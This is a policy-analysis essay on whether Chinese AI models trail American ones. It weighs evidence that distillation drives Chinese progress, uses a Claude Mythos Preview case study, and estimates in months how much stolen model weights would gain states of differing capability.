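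This probably explains much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall in the rankings after Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in late October 2026. The revision added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private tests. 祁 reports that the model had ranked fourth in the world under the old version and was twelfth under the new one by early December. It scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. No Chinese model was in the top ten.

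祁 sees this as a sign that the United States is pulling ahead again. The revision alone can't show that, because only the tests changed, and the gap may have been there all along. Finding out whether it grew would require running older American and Chinese models on the new tests and comparing the differences. But the new scores are a good reason to doubt that K3.1 Pro was only two months behind on the long, difficult work that matters most for AI research.

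Chinese developers may also prepare more carefully for well-known tests. Lambert thinks their approach to benchmarks makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are (Interconnects). gleech tested this by comparing scores on the 2024 AIME, which many models could have seen in training, with scores on the 2025 AIME, which human contestants found no harder. Scores fell by an average of 13.7 percentage points for Chinese models and 4.5 for Western ones.

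That difference could be chance. If there were no real difference, the probability of seeing one this large would be 9%, by gleech's calculation. In data from two other groups, the difference was small or absent. Before Kimi K3, gleech nevertheless guessed that the real lag was about 12 months, but the AIME comparison gives little support for such an exact number.

### Has a Chinese model ever led?

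No Chinese model has led on general measures, and none has reached the frontier of the ECI. Kimi K3 came close on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ranking third at launch behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, against 368 for Fable 5.2.

Chinese models have led on narrower measures. In July, WebDev Arena users preferred Kimi K3's web pages to those of every other model on the site, including Fable 5. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing low-level code for AI chips. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Outside language models, 祁 places ByteDance's Seedance among the world's leading video generators.

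These results suggest that a distiller can get ahead at some things. They are also what we would expect from a follower that is close behind and chooses where to concentrate its effort, because a model that is slightly worse on average can still be the best at a few things.

Forecasts based on these indexes differ as much as the measurements do. In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines and projected that Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, with Moonshot overtaking Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the extended lines never crossed. The first forecast looks doubtful after the October revision because it relied on the old tests.

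### Did the companies that distilled most do best?

The reported figures do not show that the heaviest users of distillation have the best models, which one might expect if distillation were the main source of Chinese progress. In April 2026 Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 149.9. These scores are too close to rank the models. By then Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation involving 3.4 million exchanges but had not accused Z.ai of any. Alibaba's large distillation campaign began two days after Qwen 3.6 Max came out, so it cannot explain that model's score.

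By November, the four highest-scoring open models came from Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba and MiniMax account for more than 90% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, but neither was in the top four. Tencent, which ranked second, does not appear in Anthropic's accusations or the agencies' list. DeepSeek ranked third, and Lambert thinks its reported use of Claude was too small to have noticeably affected its next model.

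This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some companies may have hidden their use of teacher models better than others, or used different teachers. Ten thousand well-chosen records of tool use may improve a model more than a million carelessly chosen ones. A company with a weak model also has more reason to distill, so heavy distillers could have mediocre models even if distillation helped them a great deal. The figures are inconsistent with a simple rule that more copying makes a better model, but they are consistent with a large benefit from distillation.

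The timing is no clearer. By SCSP's reading of the ECI, the best American model led the best Chinese model by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns that Anthropic counted. The gap then widened during 2025, when, according to the American agencies, Moonshot, Alibaba and StepFun were starting to distill on a large scale. Supporters of the distillation explanation can reply that Chinese developers could have been training on ChatGPT's answers since 2023, that DeepSeek's campaigns began just before R1, and that the gap in late 2025 might have been far wider without distillation. None of these replies is unreasonable, but the index cannot show whether they are right because,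 as SCSP's report concedes, "convergence does not establish causation".

scaling01 looked for distillation in the speed of progress instead. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. In the lag model, a pure copier with a fixed delay improves exactly as fast as its teacher, so faster progress means that the delay was shrinking, that the company was adding something of its own, or that it was getting better at these particular tests.

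scaling01 lists distillation as one possible cause. Others are that following is easier than leading, that developers can train for well-known tests, and that anyone who looks only at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies is looking at the ones whose bets paid off.

### The main reason or one of several?

According to Reuters, a US official familiar with talks between the two governments in July said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between these two, saying that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

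Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor, or even the primary one. She thought several others mattered at least as much, including legitimate ones, such as the inventiveness of Chinese scientists, and illegitimate ones, such as hacking and insiders who pass on research secrets. She also said it was unclear from public information how much distillation contributed.

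Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies, but he thought the amount of text that Moonshot and MiniMax might have taken could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He also said that using a teacher's output well is a research problem, because it sometimes makes the student worse for no obvious reason. gleech had earlier estimated that distillation explained "maybe another 5%" of why Chinese models looked better on tests than in use.

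Toner and Lambert wrote before Kimi K3 was released and before Anthropic reported the Alibaba campaign, which was larger than the three earlier campaigns combined. They might give distillation more weight today. But the unnamed US official works for a government that was pressing China on this issue, and people close to Chinese developers have an equally obvious interest in crediting their own engineers.

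Factors other than distillation could also explain this progress. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build K3 as well as distilling American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official is right about the chips, some of the progress that would otherwise be credited to distillation must be due to them. K3 was also almost twice the size of the largest earlier open model, and larger models are usually better.

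The view that distillation is one factor among several is better supported, mainly because it is a weaker claim. Chinese developers run large RL programs, have published methods that American companies adopted, and improve at things for which nobody has identified a teacher. This is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation is the core of everything they do. But one factor among several could still have a large effect. If a company would have been ten months behind without distillation and is now five months behind, distillation has halved the gap, and all the other factors could still be important.

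A better test would be to watch what happens when access gets harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. By December the evidence was mixed. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release in November than K3 had been, while the revised Artificial Analysis index showed it well behind. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of detection, because nobody has published how much text Chinese companies were still getting.

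### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest thing to an experiment began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using since at least February 24. Anthropic offered the model only to selected users through a program called Project Glasswing, so Chinese companies could not simply buy text from it. If Chinese progress depended mostly on copying the best available model, Chinese developers should have taken unusually long to match Mythos Preview.

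In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. But the Alibaba campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale, so the teachers were presumably weaker Claude models, such as Opus 4.7. A student could not have copied Mythos Preview's abilities from those models. At most, distilling them could have given it a better start on developing similar abilities by RL.

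scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, with a range from 158 to 166, and Kimi K3's at 155.5. In July, then, the best Chinese model was still about 5.5 points short, three months after the launch. Moonshot, then gaining 13.8 points a year, would need almost five more months. scaling01's trend line for Moonshot crosses 161 on December 23, which would be 8.6 months after the launch. The line for Z.ai crosses on December 31, and the line for Chinese models as a whole not until March 2027.

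A Chinese model may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner. Raschka's comparison includes only models on public sale, so it omits Mythos Preview but covers Fable 5. Fable 5's ECI score of 160 is almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview, and scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably made it by distilling the larger model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index and level with Fable 5.1.

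By this indirect route, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos Preview on one index within seven months of Mythos Preview's launch, or a little over eight months after Anthropic's staff first had it. K3.1 Pro's poor result on the revised Intelligence Index suggests that it might not match Mythos Preview on harder work. The match is also weak evidence about hacking ability, because Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from part of K3.1 Pro's training.

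The seven-month lag equals Epoch AI's long-run average and is longer than most of the lags measured in 2026. The extra two or three months may not be due to withholding the model, because Mythos Preview was also an unusually large step forward, and a follower takes longer to cover a large step whether or not it copies. The measured lag may also be some weeks too long, since Moonshot could have had a good enough model before November.

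The bigger problem is that Chinese developers lacked a strong teacher only briefly. On April 23, 16 days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and a Pro version, which Epoch AI scored at 158.2 and 159.4 respectively. Both were on public sale and scored within about three points of Mythos Preview, which was restricted. Fable 5 followed in June and was available again from July 1, four months before K3.1 Pro's release. A developer that relied entirely on distillation could have copied these models instead and reached about the same level by November.

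Other things changed during those months too. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, according to Fortune, and had a much larger base model by July. Chinese developers did not match Mythos Preview before someone sold a comparable model. If they had, it would have been strong evidence that they could manage without a teacher at the frontier. But they had so little time that their failure is very weak evidence that they need one.

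## How much would stolen weights add for a state that can already distill?

In the spring of 2026, Chinese developers could not simply buy text from Claude Mythos Preview, but a state that stole its weights could have run the model. Such a theft would add whatever the state could do with the weights that it could not already do by distilling commercially available models and downloading open-weight ones.

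Part of this value can be expressed in months. If the state would otherwise have an equally good model *m* months after the theft, and needs *d* months to get the stolen one working, then when it starts using the stolen model:

gain = *m* − *d*

A follower that trails by four months and needs one month to set up the stolen model gains three months. The gain shrinks because the follower keeps distilling. Two months after the theft, its own models are two months from matching the stolen one, and after four months they match it. From then on, the theft helps only if the follower used the stolen model to build something better.

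### What the weights provide

As Toner told the Senate, someone who steals a model's weights, unlike a distiller, can freely alter the model and gets all of its abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

The research organization RAND made a similar argument in its widely cited report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture (the design of its network) and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But RAND was comparing theft with training a model, and distillation and open-weight models now give a state cheaper alternatives to training, so theft has fewer advantages.

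One advantage of stealing weights is that the thief doesn't need a strong student model. This matters less to a state with weak developers when it can download a good model to train, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a state may not need to distill American models itself, either. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed abilities from an American model, others can distill them from that developer's model.

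Stolen weights would also give the state the whole model at once, including skills it would not have thought to ask about when distilling. In earlier experiments, small students picked up ways of reasoning more easily than facts, so a distilled model may be weakest in broad knowledge. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage expects that distillation will sometimes be insufficient, perhaps where the base model matters a lot, and that an attacker will then still want the weights.

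Stolen weights would also make further distillation more effective. A state that held them could compute the teacher's probabilities for any text, which on-policy distillation requires, and read all of the model's reasoning. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) found no evidence that distillers were getting probabilities or full hidden reasoning from commercial services. Two months later, an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), listed extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics. Theft may therefore add less access to reasoning than Sokhansanj's account implies, but it would still provide the probabilities.

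Nobody can ban a thief or limit its queries, but unlike a customer, it has to generate the text on its own chips. Suppose the stolen model has 104 billion active parameters, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so writing 150 billion tokens takes:

2 × 104 billion × 150 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations

This takes 44,000 to 175,000 chip-hours if H800 chips run at 5% to 20% of their capacity, the range Epoch AI assumes for RL. A cluster of 512 chips would finish in four days to two weeks, and renting it would cost at most about $530,000. Buying the same text could cost up to $6.8 million at the prices used earlier. A large developer could easily spare the chips, but a state with eight chips of that speed would need at least seven months.

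The remaining advantage is that a thief can get a model its developer has not released, while a distiller has to wait for the release.

### What a thief would still lack

A state would not learn how to train a model from stolen weights. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, says the weights reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the company had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could ask the model about them. A reader replied that training methods are probably not in a model's training data, but that the weights might still reveal more about the design and some of the data than Banerjee thinks.

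Open-weight models support Banerjee's main point. Someone with only R1's weights would have had to work out most of the training process that DeepSeek's paper explains. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that weights do not reveal the full pretraining text or which parts the developer filtered out.

A thief who had the weights but not the architecture might struggle even to run the model. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that reconstructing an unfamiliar design could take from many person-months to millions of person-years. The commenter thought this situation unrealistic, because anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal important parts of the code too. The thief might then also learn some of the developer's training methods, but from the code and documents rather than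 the weights.

The thief also needs hardware, and serving many users takes far more of it than loading the model. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. They leave open whether computing power for running models will become decisive for national power. If it does, two states with the same weights could be very unequal, because a state with 5,000 chips could run only a thousandth as many copies as one with five million similar chips.

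The shortage of hardware also makes theft a poor way to earn money. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI does. If the stolen model were better than anything on sale, he expects its developer would respond by releasing its own best model.

Finally, a single theft gives a state one model that slowly becomes outdated, while distillation gives it new material every time the leader releases something. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, since companies would tighten their security afterward, though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. A state would stay about a month behind for as long as it kept stealing every new model.

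A strong developer could improve the stolen model with its own inventions. If these added 4 points and the leader was gaining 2 points a month, the developer would have the world's best model only if it finished this work within two months.

### Three rivals

The table shows the estimated gain for three kinds of state. In the "released" column, the leader sells each model as soon as it is ready. In the "unreleased" column, the leader uses each model internally for six months before selling it, and the thief takes it on the day it is finished. I assume that the strong developers' models and the best open-weight models both trail the models on sale by four months, which is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in early 2026.

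The other assumption is how long each state needs to get the stolen model working. Applied Compute was training Kimi K3 within a month of its release, so the table uses one month for strong developers. The figures of two months for weak developers and three months for a state with almost no engineers or chips are guesses.

| Rival | Best alternative to theft | Gain from a released model | Gain from an unreleased model | What it could do with the weights |
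|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier developers and large computing power | Its own distilled models | 3 months | 9 months | Run many copies, train the model further and use it for AI research |
| Large computing power but weak developers | Open-weight models | 2 months | 8 months | Run many copies, but probably improve them little |
| Neither | Open-weight models on a few servers | 1 month | 7 months | Run a few copies, or sell the weights |

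In the table, the weakest developers gain slightly less from theft than the strongest, because they can download a good model and take longer to set up a stolen one. The threshold claim suggested that they would gain the most. The order depends on the guesses about setup time, but open-weight models clearly remove much of the advantage a weak state would otherwise gain from theft.

That depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they have announced no final policy. If the companies stopped publishing for a year and nobody else filled the gap, the newest open-weight model would fall from four months behind to 16. Stealing a released model would then gain the state with weak developers 14 months and the state with neither developers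 nor chips 13 months. Distilling newer models into an old open-weight one could reduce either state's gain from theft. China's own developers would keep their closed models, so their gain from theft would not change.

Counting months also leaves out how differently these states could use a model. A few copies would not transform an economy or run a large research program, but they might be enough for a small team of hackers. Banerjee lists removing safeguards as a reason for theft, since it would allow uses such as mass surveillance and weapons development. People can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, so theft mainly adds the dangerous abilities that open models lack, such as the hacking skill that Moonshot held back from K3.1 Pro.

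A state with few chips could also sell the stolen weights. Banerjee thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for them, but he doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

We can roughly check the top row of the table against the record of Chinese models. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5 about five months after Fable 5 launched, so a thief who stole Fable 5 at launch and needed a month to set it up would have gained about four months. Moonshot matched Mythos Preview a little over eight months after Anthropic's staff first had it, so a thief who stole it then and needed the same month of setup would have gained more than seven months.

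These estimates rely on one index. If Chinese models really trail by 12 months, as gleech guessed before Kimi K3 came out, stealing a released model would save their developers 11 months.

### The case that theft adds little

The belief that stolen weights are of limited use is older than the recent Chinese models. *Lock Down the Labs*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, says that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much. Aschenbrenner was worried about later models.

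The argument has become stronger as open-weight models have improved. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 had drawn attention for matching the agent abilities of models such as Claude Opus 4.8. A state that can download such a model has much less reason to risk a diplomatic crisis by stealing Opus's weights.

In a reply to RAND, the security engineer Alec Muffett argues that theft of weights will become less important. He compares AI models with the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films, all of which people once tried to control. He says less than two years passed between news of the first leak of a big company's proprietary model and news of hobbyists running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers.

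Muffett is probably right that control over any particular model eventually stops mattering. But control over a model that is far ahead today may still matter, since a government might care greatly about having a new hacking tool or research assistant six months early.

Stealing a released model may also add little because a state's engineers can often already use it as a research assistant through resold accounts, even when its developer forbids this. Theft would add privacy and access that nobody can cut off.

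### The case for unreleased models

Banerjee accepts much of this, but sees considerable value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast. A thief could use it to speed up its own research by the same factor, he says, making it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. He thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may be less worth stealing.

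Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was similar, that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and use it to start its own, erasing any American lead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that China could distill a stolen internal model into smaller ones that need less computing power, which would partly make up for its lack of chips.

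The lag model shows when this would let a follower take the lead. Suppose the leader has a hidden model 12 points better than the best model on sale, which the follower has already matched. The leader releases nothing for the next six months. Without the hidden model, the leader's research would add 24 points a year and the follower's would add 12, because the follower has fewer chips. That ratio is close to Parrack's estimate. The hidden model makes research five times as fast for whoever has it, and the table assumes that a thief can use it immediately.

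| What the leader does | Follower after six months, without theft | Follower after six months, with theft |
|---|---|---|
| Continues its research | 66 points behind | 30 points behind |
| Stops its research | 6 points behind | 30 points ahead |

Without a theft, the leader gains 60 points and the follower gains 6, so the gap grows from 12 to 66. With the stolen model, the follower starts level and gains 30, so it ends 30 points behind. Theft more than halves the final gap, but the follower still falls behind because the leader has more computing power. To take the lead, the follower would need more chips, or the leader's research would have to slow to less than half its new speed. Aschenbrenner thought either might happen, since China could build more computing power than the United States and might be less cautious.

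Theft is therefore most dangerous to a leader that plans to slow down. A company might pause, believing that its rivals can copy only its older models, when one of them has already stolen the model that the company thought too dangerous to release.

The fivefold speed-up is Banerjee's hypothetical. METR's best guess for Anthropic in October 2026 implies that AI assistance made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With that speed-up and no pause, the follower would end 26 points behind without theft and 10 points behind with it. Of the 16 points gained by stealing, 12 would come from the model's own abilities and 4 from faster research. With a fivefold speed-up, 24 of the 36 points gained would come from faster research. Most of the value Banerjee describes therefore depends on future models being much better research assistants than today's.

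Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of theft. The follower would already have some help from its own models and would run fewer copies of the stolen one, so theft would speed up its research by less than the table assumes.

An unreleased model could also be valuable for hacking. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much of the world's most important software people could repair during months of private access to a model like Mythos Preview. A state that stole the model during those months could use it to look for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. This search would not require a large research program, so even a state with few chips might gain a lot this way.

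In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race between American and Chinese AI companies, China steals the best American model early in 2027. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, explains the assumptions that China stays about six months behind the best internal American models until the theft, and that the theft narrows the gap considerably. Because these are assumptions, they aren't evidence of what theft would achieve.

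### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

No confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026.

RAND wrote in 2024 that in at least one case, "and arguably two", one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both models leaked to the public, and neither leak is known to have been the work of a foreign state.

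Toner's examples of confirmed theft all involve secrets other than model weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, over stolen files mostly about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

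The word "stealing" has caused some confusion. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology, but the administration's accusation against Moonshot, like the agencies' September advisory, concerned distillation. Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation "model theft", because a distiller never gets the weights or the source code.

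The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Brundage notes that a company might be breached without the public finding out, and Banerjee thinks a state would avoid publishing a stolen model because exposure would harm it diplomatically. If an intelligence agency kept the model for its own use, the theft would not show up in public test scores. According to Dean, security professionals polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

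### Guarding weights or limiting access to outputs

If theft adds only a few months, an American company gains little against a strong rival by spending heavily to guard the weights of a model already on sale. CNAS argues that American companies have invested a great deal in protecting weights, and that distillation gets around this protection because it doesn't require access to them. On this view, more of the effort should go into finding distillers and cutting off their access.

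However, the open-weight models that make theft less valuable can also make limits on outputs less useful. A state that wants an ability Kimi already has can download Kimi. Sokhansanj therefore suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities and whether open-weight models already provide the same help. Toner warned Congress against measures that target distillation at the expense of other priorities, such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. She also wanted Congress to press companies to improve their cybersecurity.

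If the greatest danger is the theft of an unreleased research model, guarding weights should come before limiting customers' access, because such a model has no customers. Brundage thinks protecting the most important weights is realistic, because they are very large files and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. He also argues that this protection is worth developing even if companies don't apply it to every model.

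Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree about what else to guard. Aschenbrenner thought secret training methods needed protection even sooner than weights did, and that stealing them could be worth as much to China as ten times the computing power. Brundage expects protecting most of these secrets would cost too much, since a researcher can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Aschenbrenner's concern is serious for a state with strong developers and many chips, because stolen methods would help it build the next model as well. A state without such developers would have more use for finished weights.

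Effective limits on model outputs would also make theft more attractive. If those limits lengthened a strong follower's delay from four months to eight, stealing a released model would save it seven months instead of three. A company that makes its models harder to distill therefore has more reason to guard their weights.

The best division of effort also changes over a model's life. While a company keeps a model to itself, it should concentrate on protecting the weights and any methods a rival could use to build an equivalent. When it starts selling the model, it also has to watch for distillers. Once open-weight models have caught up, a rival state has little left to gain from stealing the model, though the company still has customers and trade secrets to protect.
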